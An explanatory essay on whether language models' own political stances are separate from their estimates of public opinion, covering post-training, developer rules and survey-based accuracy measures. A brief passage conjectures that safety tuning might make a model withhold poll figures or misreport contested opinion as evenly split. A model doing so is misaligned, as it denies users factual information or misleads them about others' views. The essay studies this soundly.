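# Whether language models can know what people believe independently of the views they express

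## A model's own stance and its estimate of what people think

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on nearly every subject people argue about. Some of those questions invite the model to take a side, while others are about how many people take each side and how opinion divides within a country. The two are easy to confuse because a researcher can use a single survey question to get both kinds of answer.

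Take the death penalty. A pollster asks, "Do you favour or oppose the death penalty for people convicted of murder?" and offers three answers: favour, oppose, not sure. A researcher can put the same question to a model in at least three ways:

- "What do you think?"
- "Answer as a 60-year-old Republican would."
- "What percentage of US adults choose each answer?"

A model's stance is the view it expresses as its own, for example when a user asks "What do you think?" Declaring neutrality or refusing to take sides also counts as a stance. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) give the example of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which answered that the death penalty shouldn't exist. No survey could show that answer to be right or wrong. Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to nine models, and stated that such questions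 have no "correct" answer. They also declined to credit the models with opinions of their own, and treated the output as a reflection of the people who had shaped each model. Social scientists often separate an attitude, which is a durable orientation towards something, from an opinion, which is its visible expression, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*. A stance is likewise something a model expresses, whether or not it has an underlying attitude.

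When a model is asked to answer as a 60-year-old Republican, it simulates a respondent. A single reply cannot be wrong, since some 60-year-old Republicans support executions and others oppose them. Santurkar and colleagues gave models such personas in three ways: an earlier survey answer naming the group, a short biography in free text, and an instruction to pretend. Most models' answers moved towards the group's, but only modestly. A researcher can collect many such replies, tally them like survey responses, and compare the result with a real survey. The researcher calculates the resulting percentage without the model ever stating how many people hold the view.

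Only the request for percentages requires a population estimate, meaning the share of a named group that would choose each answer. This is a factual claim, which a polling firm can check by surveying a sample of that group. The check is imperfect because surveys have sampling error and opinion may change after the model's training data end, but there is still a right answer, so the estimate can be more or less accurate.

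Confusing a model's own answer with its estimate of what people think leads to bad inferences. Researchers can measure the probability that a model gives to each answer option before it responds, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% to approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that such models fail to capture the subtleties of human opinion. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because they had asked the model to answer the survey, not to state Biden's approval rating. The 99% is weak evidence about what it would have said if they had asked for the rating.

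### Four combinations

Suppose a sound survey finds 55% of US adults in favour of the death penalty, 40% opposed and 5% unsure (the figures are invented). A model may be neutral or partisan on the issue, and its estimate of public opinion may be accurate or inaccurate, which gives four cases.

| | Accurate estimate | Inaccurate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral stance | Declines to take a side; puts support at 54% | Declines to take a side; puts support at 30% |
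| Partisan stance | Argues for abolition; puts support at 56% | Argues for abolition; puts support at 30% |

"Partisan" covers any side a model takes, including one its developer chose. A model can argue for abolition and still put support at 56%, just as many campaigners read the polls closely and know they are losing. When the abolitionist model puts support at 30%, the error favors its own side. This resembles what psychologists call the false consensus effect in people, but one wrong figure is far too little to establish such a tendency.

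A model's errors about what people think are probably hardest to notice when the model sounds neutral, because nothing in its tone makes the user suspicious. These errors don't have to favour either side. A model trained to be balanced might describe every dispute as an even split, even when 85% of people agree.

A teacher preparing a class debate, or a person wondering whether they are alone in a view, might ask a model what other people think. If the model wrongly reports its own view as the common one, it misinforms them about other people without giving them an argument they could evaluate.

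### How a model acquires a stance

Developers first train a network on a very large body of text. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it simply continues text. Given the opening of an abolitionist pamphlet, it will tend to continue in the same spirit. If the text is "In a new poll, the share of Americans who favour the death penalty was", it will produce a number. It has tendencies but no settled stance, which Ma and colleagues describe with a borrowed phrase, "a superposition of perspectives".

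Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In an earlier edition of its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) explains that the models can continue any input, but that it has fine-tuned them on conversations in which they play only the assistant. Developers usually do this in stages, though the order and mixture vary.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations with good answers and continue the same next-token training on them. If the sample answers to political questions don't take a side, the model learns not to take one. In preference optimisation, people (or another model working from written guidelines) compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and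 training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, partly to preserve what it had already learned.

Scoring that consistently favours one answer can wipe out a nearly even split. In the idealised case, where training runs to its optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives "oppose" 45% and "favour" 55%, and "oppose" scores 5β higher, the odds of "oppose" grow by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and its probability rises from 45% to just over 99%. A similar effect may explain the 99% for Biden, although comparing finished models can't establish the mechanism.

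Santurkar and colleagues found a difference in stance between base models and those trained on human feedback. On their scale, where 1 means a perfect match with a group's answers, the base model davinci scored 0.773 with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 was further from both groups but closer to liberals, scoring 0.683 with conservatives and 0.721 with liberals.

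Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse or take care on harmful or sensitive subjects. It can use any of the methods above. Its most obvious targets are requests for things like weapon-building instructions, but a developer may also want caution on abortion, immigration or religion, where people disagree a great deal. If any part of post-training disturbs a model's knowledge of human disagreement, safety tuning is therefore a plausible candidate.

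### Reasons to expect separation, and reasons to doubt it

The case for treating a model's stance and its estimate of public opinion as separate is that the estimate is a learned fact, while the stance is a way of behaving. Newspapers and polling firms publish figures on the death penalty, and a base model can learn them as it learns the populations of cities. Training the model to stay neutral then changes how it responds when someone asks for its view. The arithmetic above applies to one prompt at a time, so a preference for "oppose" as a reply to "What do you think?" is not, on its own, a reason for the reply to "What percentage?" to change. Developers also have no obvious motive to reward wrong poll figures.

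OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points to the same conclusion, though its argument has another purpose. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success has an objective criterion, as in mathematics, but that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make among values. An estimate of what a population believes has an objective criterion, so if OpenAI is right, more capable models should tend to get better at estimating opinion, while their stances stay where developers set them.

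There are two serious reasons to doubt a model's estimates of what people think. First, nobody has polled people on most of the questions a user might ask, so the model must infer the answer from a general picture of who believes what, and that picture comes from the same text that shaped its stance. Second, the people who write most of that text are not a random sample of the public. Santurkar and colleagues found that the answers of every model they tested were a poor match for the views of people over 65, Mormons and the widowed. They tested the models' own answers rather than their estimates of what each group thinks, but a model that has seen little writing by a group has less to go on in either task.

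The other reason is that the same parameters produce both replies, so training aimed at one can change the other. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. A model rewarded for withholding its opinion on abortion might learn to withhold everything about abortion, including poll figures. One rewarded for balanced answers might learn to report that public opinion is evenly split. These are conjectures that would take experiments to settle. A model that declines to give a figure may still contain the information, whereas one that confidently reports an even split may have lost it or may be expressing it badly.

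### What developers ask for

OpenAI published its latest revision of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency. The model should be objective on contested questions by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it.

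This default is firmer than most. In its March account, OpenAI explained that context may shift a model's tone, but only an explicit instruction may override truthfulness or objectivity. The company also promised never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation outside the user's view, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. These policies are not a sharp change. The October 2025 edition already mentioned "a neutral political stance" when it explained why a model needs defaults. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the new text with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice, though it criticizes many of the new examples.

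On the death penalty, the rules would have the model treat "What do you think?" objectively and would let it play the 60-year-old Republican, since the user has explicitly asked for that. The request for percentages falls under the general duty of honesty, which Newsroom America summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The model would breach that duty if it confidently gave a wrong figure. Arguably, it would also do so if it left the premise unchallenged when a user began "since nearly everyone supports the death penalty", since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. But these are applications of general rules, and the objectivity default sets no separate standard for reporting how opinion divides.

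Anthropic's equivalent document is its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude. The company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and it writes that Claude "should err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions", a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. Claude should also generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. That guideline alone does not settle how Claude should reply when a user asks "What do you think?", because that user has solicited an opinion.

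"Balanced information" is also a less exact standard than accurate information. If 85% of people hold a view, a report that gives both sides equal room is balanced in one sense but misleads readers about public opinion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also requires Claude to be honest and avoid deceptive actions, so the sensible reading is that Claude should report the 85% figure. But readers have to infer this from the requirements for balance and honesty, neither of which is about estimating opinion.

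The wording of such a passage may affect more than the conduct it describes. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that the constitution "plays a crucial role in our training process" and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. A sentence about balance, written to guide Claude's stance, therefore has some influence on the parameters that also produce its estimates of what people think. OpenAI also trains its models towards its Model Spec, though it describes that document as written mainly for humans.

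Models do not always follow their published rules. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover the whole document, from personality to safety, with no separate figure for stance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, with the October 2026 revision, the company again acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

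OpenAI also tested political bias directly in an evaluation published in October 2025. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the evaluation was aimed at models that act as if they had personal political opinions, amplify a user's emotional political language or cover contested topics from one side. The article objects that OpenAI never defined "bias". A model could avoid all these faults and still misjudge public opinion, for example by telling a user that 30% of Americans favour the death penalty when the true figure is 55%.

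## How accuracy about human opinion is measured

A model that estimates support for the death penalty at 30% is wrong only if a good survey finds a different figure. To check the estimate, a researcher needs survey data, a way to get comparable numbers from the model, and a measure of the gap between the two. Researchers have made different choices about all three, and the same model can look well informed or very poorly informed depending on those choices.

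### Survey data

Santurkar and colleagues turned their 1,498 Pew questions into OpinionQA, a public dataset that covers only the United States. The questions come from 15 surveys Pew ran between April 2017 and July 2021 on subjects such as guns, race, privacy and family life. Pew sends these surveys to its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people recruited by mail from randomly selected home addresses. Between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered each survey. Some kinds of people are more likely than others to reply, so Pew gives each respondent a weight to correct for this. The share of a group that chose an answer is the total weight of the members who chose it divided by the total weight of the group. The shares for all the answers to a question make up the group's response distribution. OpinionQA has a distribution for the whole sample and for each of 60 groups, such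 as Democrats, Catholics or people over 65.

The usual source for other countries is GlobalOpinionQA. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled its 2,556 questions in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, taking 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They warn that these surveys were not designed for language models and may not validly measure a model's opinions. This concern applies mostly to a model's own answers rather than to its estimates of what a population believes.

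The World Values Survey has run seven waves of interviews since 1981. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Many questions are repeated across waves, so the data also show how opinion has changed. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found 144 opinion questions in the latest wave suitable for testing models, and 75 that appear in all of the last three waves.

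*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA with 18 other datasets into a single benchmark. It has 7,167 test cases about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups. Besides opinions, it covers economic choices, personality tests and ratings of jokes. Only eight of the 20 datasets come from representative samples. Where the respondents were paid online workers, their answers are the "ground truth", and the prompt describes the group accordingly.

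### Four ways to get a distribution from a model

A survey produces a distribution because many people answer it. With a single model, researchers have four ways to get one.

**Token probabilities.** The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options, ending in "Answer:", and records the probability of each letter being the next token. Other tokens usually get some probability too, so the researcher divides each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. If A, B, C and D get 0.45, 0.27, 0.135 and 0.045, the total is 0.90 and the distribution is 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial developers restrict or withhold.

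In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts the answers. If the prompt never changes and the model replies with a single letter, each answer's share will approach its token probability, so sampling is just a slower way to get the same numbers. It becomes a different method when the model reasons before answering, or when each run has its own persona and the replies serve as simulated respondents. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) used 100 personas per group in one test, which left about ten answers to each question. With so few answers, the standard error for an option the model would choose half the time is about 16 percentage points.

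In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models to write 30 answers in a single reply, as a string such as ABBBAABDD. The model can see the answers it has already written, so it can try to balance the mixture, which it cannot do when each answer comes from a separate run.

To give a **verbalised distribution**, the model writes out a percentage for each answer. Hu and colleagues asked for whole numbers adding up to 100, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the options. The method also works with base models, but their replies vary more, so *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) averages several replies.

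Only the last method always yields a population estimate, and even its wording can mix role-play with estimation. Hu and colleagues, for example, told the model that it was a group of people with certain characteristics before asking it for percentages. The other methods can measure different things depending on the prompt. Token probabilities after "What do you think?" describe a stance, while those after "Which answer would most Americans give?" describe a guess about the majority.

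### Why a token probability is not a headcount

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes the probability of a piece of text, of a response, and of an event. It argues that researchers confuse the three when they treat token probabilities as the model's beliefs about the world, which they often do.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the probability that a text about the coin continues with "heads" need not be 60%, because it depends on how people write, and people don't report events in proportion to how often they happen. For example, models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

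The probability of a response depends on what the responder is trying to achieve. Someone predicting tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should always say "heads". They will be right 60% of the time, whereas saying "heads" on a random 60% of tosses and "tails" on the rest would make them right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model trained to give correct answers should therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads", even if its estimate of the coin's bias is exactly right.

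The event itself has a probability of 60%. Wagner and Abend argue that, unless developers train a separate estimator, the sound way to get this number is to have the model state it in its answer.

Their argument is about events, but it also applies to how common a view is in a population. Suppose 55% of Americans favour the death penalty. The probability that a model continues a text with "I favour it" depends on who writes about executions and where. How it replies when a user asks for its view depends on what post-training rewarded. If a researcher asks it to guess one random American's answer, the best guess is "favour" every time. None of these probabilities has to be 55%, and a model that knew the true figure could still put 99% on one answer.

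A test by Meister and colleagues supports this. They gave models a coin's bias in the prompt and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the stated bias, while written sequences of flips and verbalised distributions were much closer to it. Because the prompt included the bias, missing information cannot explain the error.

Wagner and Abend also object to models whose answers mirror the population. They cite a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model that matched this distribution would tell roughly one user in ten that the Earth is flat. They would rather it told every user that most people think the Earth is round and some do not. They add that the share of people who believe something is not the probability that it is true, and they criticise Meister and colleagues for treating human variation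 as the target. That criticism has less force when the question is about the population, since "10%" is a good answer to "How many Americans think the Earth is flat?"

Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, though they regard this as a fault in the model's knowledge or reasoning that further training could fix. They also accept that token probabilities would match the world if the training text consisted of faithful reports in the right proportions. A base model continuing a list of survey replies is arguably closer to that condition than a chatbot answering a user, which is some reason to keep using token probabilities for base models. A better way of asking also does not remove every error. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave models personas with two traits, the errors mostly followed just one trait, whether they used token probabilities,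 repeated sampling or stated counts.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a survey question has four ordered answers, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", and people split 50/30/15/5. A model estimates 40/35/15/10. The table compares that estimate with a uniform guess, which gives every answer 25%, and with a model that gives 100% to the most common answer.

| | Distribution (%) | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance | Normalised entropy | Score |
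|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50/30/15/5 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 100 |
| Estimate | 40/35/15/10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 67 |
| Uniform guess | 25/25/25/25 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority answer only | 100/0/0/0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | −67 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Here the differences are 10, 5, 0 and 5 points, which add up to 20, so the distance is 10 points, or 0.10. This is the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions match. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap.

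Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers. If an estimate wrongly moves 10% of people from "strongly favour" to "favour", the distance is 0.10, and it is still 0.10 if the estimate moves them to "strongly oppose", which is a much worse mistake. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far people have to move. It is 0.10 for the first mistake and 0.30 for the second, because "strongly oppose" is three steps away. When neighbouring answers are one step apart, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of running totals. In the example, the human totals are 50, 80 and 95 and the estimate's are 40, 75 and 90. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 0.20 steps per person. The measure assumes that all steps are equally large, and it can't be used for answers that have no order, such as a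 list of religions.

Santurkar and colleagues calculated alignment by dividing this distance by its largest possible value (three, with four answers) and subtracting the result from 1. The estimate scores 0.93, but even the uniform guess scores 0.75, so a score on this scale means little unless we know what a model with no knowledge would score.

Other studies use measures from information theory. Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is also common, but it becomes infinite if a model gives 0% to an answer that even one person chose. This is one reason Hu and colleagues preferred total variation.

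Entropy measures how evenly a single distribution spreads its answers. It equals −Σ p log p, where p is the share for each answer, and dividing by the logarithm of the number of possible answers scales it from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). The estimate has a higher entropy than the human answers, 0.90 against 0.82, so it makes the public look more divided than it is. Entropy does not measure accuracy, because an estimate of 5/15/30/50 would have the same entropy as the human answers while reversing the order of their shares.

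The SimBench score compares a model's error with that of a uniform guess:

Score = 100 × (1 − distance from humans to the model's answer ÷ distance from humans to a uniform guess)

Both distances are total variation. The estimate scores 100 × (1 − 0.10/0.30), or 67. The model that puts 100% on the majority answer correctly identifies the most popular answer but scores −67, well below a uniform guess. Meister and colleagues found the same ordering on their benchmark, where the average total variation distance was 0.363 for a uniform guess and about 0.71 for the correct majority answer. The ordering depends on the measure, because in the worked example the uniform guess and the majority answer have the same Wasserstein distance, 0.75.

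In practice, SimBench divides every error in a dataset by the average distance between the human answers and a uniform guess across that dataset, rather than by each question's own distance. Using each question's own distance would mean dividing by zero when people split perfectly evenly, and if they split 26/25/25/24, an error of only 0.05 would give a score of −400. If the average distance were 0.40, the estimate in the example would score 75 and the majority answer −25.

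This keeps the numbers stable, but flat answers now score very well on evenly divided questions and badly on questions where people agree, whatever the model knows. A uniform guess still scores 0 on average, but it would score about 98 on the 26/25/25/24 question. The overall score also doesn't include the distance between the model's predictions and a uniform guess, and a model can miss the human answers in some other direction. Hu and colleagues' best result, 40.8, therefore can't support their interpretation that the model's predictions were closer to a uniform guess than to the human answers.

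### Calibration and accuracy

A model's population estimates are calibrated if the statements it puts at 70% support have average real support of about 70%, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. Suppose four statements have real support of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. A model that estimates 50% for each is perfectly calibrated, because their average support is 50%, but its estimates are off by 30 points on average and don't distinguish popular statements from unpopular ones. A model that estimates 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% is badly calibrated, because every estimate is too high, but it is far more useful, because each estimate is off by only 10 points and the statements are in the right order.

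*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows a similar problem with models' confidence in their own answers. In a simulation with 100,000 questions, an estimator based on each question's difficulty, but not on the model's actual answer, scored well on calibration and on distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model could likewise produce well-calibrated population estimates from a rough picture of how widely opinions tend to be held, with little information about any particular opinion.

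When researchers have only individual answers to score against, not a distribution, they need a proper scoring rule, which gives a model its best expected score when it reports the true share. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the actual answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), is proper. If 55% of people say yes, a model that states 55% has an expected penalty of 0.2475, and a model that states 100% has one of 0.45. The absolute difference is not proper, because stating 55% gives an expected penalty of 0.495 and stating 100% gives only 0.45, which rewards the model for exaggerating the majority. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) applies the Brier score to individual survey answers and labels the result calibration, but the score also improves when a model tells respondents apart, so it mixes calibration with accuracy.

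### Where measurements go wrong

The order of the options can matter more than their content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and read the token probabilities. Every model showed a substantial bias towards the answer labelled A. GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on the order of the options for sex. The usual remedy is to average the results over many different orders. When they did this, they found that the base models had differed from one another mostly because of the labels. After averaging, these models gave almost equal probability to every option on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no.

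Shuffling answer options is awkward when they form a scale, because their order is part of the meaning, and Pew doesn't randomise such scales. Santurkar and colleagues kept Pew's order for their main results and checked those results by shuffling the options.

Flat answers also cause a subtler error, because a model that spreads its probability evenly will appear to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in census data and in the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. It could also explain why Santurkar and colleagues found that every model matched people over 65 and the widowed poorly. In the Pew data, those are the age group and the marital status whose answers are furthest from an even split. The low scores are therefore not good evidence that the models were trained on too little text by older people, though they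 may have been. In the census comparison, even GPT-4, whose answers came closest to the human data, was nearer to the census result than to a uniform guess on only six of the 25 questions. The study did not test how well the models could estimate the census figures, because it had them answer the questionnaire themselves.

Some studies compare only average answers, which can completely hide how divided people are. If the four answers are numbered from 1 to 4, a country where half the people strongly favour a policy and half strongly oppose it has an average of 2.5. So does a country split evenly between the two middle answers. The total variation distance between the two countries' answers is 1, the maximum, yet a model that predicted one country's answers for the other would get a perfect score on averages.

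Correlations between averages can also be high when a model greatly understates the differences between countries. If real support in three countries is 20%, 50% and 80%, and a model estimates 45%, 50% and 55%, the correlation is perfect even though the gap between the highest and lowest countries has shrunk from 60 points to 10. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) scores models against each society's average, but accounts for this problem by separately measuring how much the models compress the differences.

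The survey figures are estimates too. In that study, about a fifth of the variation between societies was noise from the choice of respondents, so even a model that gave every society's true average would reach a correlation of only 0.90 with the survey. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured the noise in Pew's data by splitting each group at random into two halves. The average total variation distance between the halves was 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, such as Hispanic adults, and 0.147 for groups defined by three. A perfect estimate would differ from the full group's results by roughly half as much, because the full group has twice as many people as each half and only one side of the comparison is noisy.

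Ignoring this noise can produce false findings. In the same study, the models' average error for unusual combinations such as Republican atheists was 0.277, but 0.099 of that was noise from the small number of real Republican atheists in the sample. The remaining 0.178 was below the average error for more typical groups, so the models only seemed to do especially badly with unusual combinations.

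The model's answers can be noisy too. A sequence of 30 answers is a small sample, and Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. That is more than the error of the estimate in the worked example, so a model that sampled perfectly would have looked less accurate than one that estimated the distribution imperfectly. Repeating the same request also changes the answer. In four runs by Rennard and Xypolopoulos, GPT-4o-mini's stated distributions differed by about 0.119 from one run to the next.

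OpinionQA's newest answers are from July 2021, and opinion on some of its subjects has probably changed since. If the prompt asks what Americans think without giving a date, a model that reports current opinion will lose marks wherever opinion has changed. Liu and colleagues found that models matched the latest wave of the World Values Survey better than the two before it, so the age of the data can affect the score. Putting the survey's date in the prompt would at least make the question fair.

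The opposite danger is that the model has already seen the results. Hu and colleagues think this is unlikely to have distorted SimBench much, because most of its data sit in specialised files that web scrapers can't easily read, and even the best models scored only about 60 out of 100 on OpinionQA, where memorisation would be easiest. Rennard and Xypolopoulos similarly argue that the models' errors for single-trait groups, about two to four times the sampling noise, were too large for models that were copying published tables. Both arguments count against wholesale memorisation but don't rule out partial recall, since polling firms publish many headline results on ordinary web pages.

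Whether recall of published poll results is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A model that reproduces a poll result from its training data gives a useful answer to a user who asks how many Americans favour the death penalty. But accuracy on published questions is weak evidence that a model would be accurate on questions nobody has polled. Testing it on a poll published after its training cutoff rules out recall, although opinion may have changed since the cutoff.

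## Model estimates checked against polls and surveys

A researcher can check a population estimate against a survey without knowing the model's stance. The studies below do this to measure how accurate the estimates are. With one partial exception, they did not ask the models for their own views, so the results can't directly show whether a model's errors follow its stance. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so a newer check gives a better idea of what a user would get today.

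### Accuracy on new polls

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked models' estimates against the results of 250 questions that pollsters in nine countries had asked between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Every model's training had ended before then, so the models can't have memorised the results. Sixteen models without web access, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, estimated the percentage of people who chose each answer. The three smallest models were poor at stating percentages, so the researchers used their adjusted token probabilities instead.

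They measured accuracy in people. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people:

r = V ÷ G

G is the model's squared error, summed over the answers and averaged over the questions. V is the same error for a sample of one person. For a single question, V equals Σ θ(1 − θ), where θ is the true share for each answer. On a question that splits 60/40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. If a model estimates 67/33, G is 0.07² + 0.07², or 0.0098, and the estimate is as accurate as a sample of V/G, or about 49, respondents.

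On the new polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a random sample of 49 respondents. GPT-6 Astra's matched a sample of 35, and those of the weakest model, the small open model OLMo 3 7B, matched a sample of just 7. On a 60/40 question, samples of those sizes have typical errors of about 7, 8 and 19 points, compared with 1.5 points for a sample of 1,000. Giving every answer the same share matched a sample of about 5, so OLMo's estimates were little better than that baseline. The best model's estimates were accurate enough to distinguish a lopsided issue from a divided one, but not to show which side leads in a close contest.

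Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Bang and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5.2 on 961 questions from older surveys, where it was as accurate overall as a sample of 23 respondents. On half of those questions it did better than a sample of 59 would have, but the worst tenth of the questions produced half of its total squared error. It was as accurate as a sample of 45 on the European Social Survey, but only as accurate as a sample of 17 on the main African and Latin American surveys. The new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, which helps explain the higher scores on them.

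On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, the same model's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 345 respondents. Its next-best result on an older survey was equivalent to 79 respondents, so it had probably memorised some of the answers. But memorisation can't explain the results on the new polls, where the sixteen models ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys.

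The models also made many of the same mistakes. When Claude Fable 5.2 missed by more than five points on the older surveys, GPT-6 Astra erred in the same direction 93% of the time. On the new polls, combining all sixteen models produced estimates as accurate as a sample of 50 respondents, compared with 49 for the best model alone. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore only weak evidence that their figure is correct.

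### Comparison with individual people

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of the 555 American participants rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May 2025 they asked GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, to estimate the average American rating for each scenario.

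GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89) and missed by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants gave ratings that were further from the averages. Participants could only give whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded the model's estimates to match, it still beat 553 of them. The researchers repeated the test in August 2025 with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rounded estimates beat 96% to 99% of participants. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at telling which behaviours people find more acceptable (R² = 0.91) but worse at placing them on the scale, with an average error of 0.81 points.

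The comparison favors the models, because the participants gave their own ratings while the models predicted the average. A woman who knows that most people dislike kissing in a cinema, but doesn't mind it herself, is scored as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that a rating of appropriateness is largely a report of a shared norm. That is plausible for belching in church but would be much less plausible for the death penalty. On Bang and colleagues' scale, one person's own answer scores one respondent by definition, and even a flat guess scores four or five. Beating a typical individual therefore takes little knowledge, although beating the most conventional of 555 people takes more. A fairer comparison would have people guess the average too, as researchers have done with survey questions.

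The R² doesn't depend on the comparison with individuals. It is good evidence that GPT-4.5 knew the average ratings, but not that it knew how much people disagreed.

### Estimates for political groups

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested only one model, GPT-4o mini, on contested political questions. OpenAI released this small model in 2024. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, they had the model answer 20 times as a random member of the group and separately asked it what share of the group would choose each answer.

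The verbalised distribution was closer to the survey in 1,299 of the 1,680 cases, or 77.3%. The simulated respondents agreed far too much, and often all 20 gave the same answer. Such agreement helped only when nearly everyone in the real group agreed too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar result, with a single request for the distribution cutting the gap to the human results by more than half.

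The advantage of direct estimates may be smaller in newer models. When Bang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 play a panel of sixteen people, the panel's combined answers were as accurate as a sample of 22 respondents, compared with 23 for the model's direct estimate. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 16 and 20. But the studies differ in design, because Bang and colleagues used a panel of personas and Gong and colleagues repeated one prompt.

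Even when GPT-4o mini stated percentages, its estimate of a group's average opinion was off by 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 15 points on a yes/no question. The errors were largest for conservatives. Gong and colleagues' regression implies average errors of roughly 19 points for very conservative groups, 17 for conservative ones, 13 for both liberal categories and 12 for moderates. Gender and race made almost no difference to the error.

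This measure ignores the direction of errors, so the model may have made very conservative people look too moderate or too extreme. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that a left-leaning model misunderstands the right. The paper also notes that GPT-4o mini's training data run to October 2023, seven months after the survey's release, so they may include some of the results.

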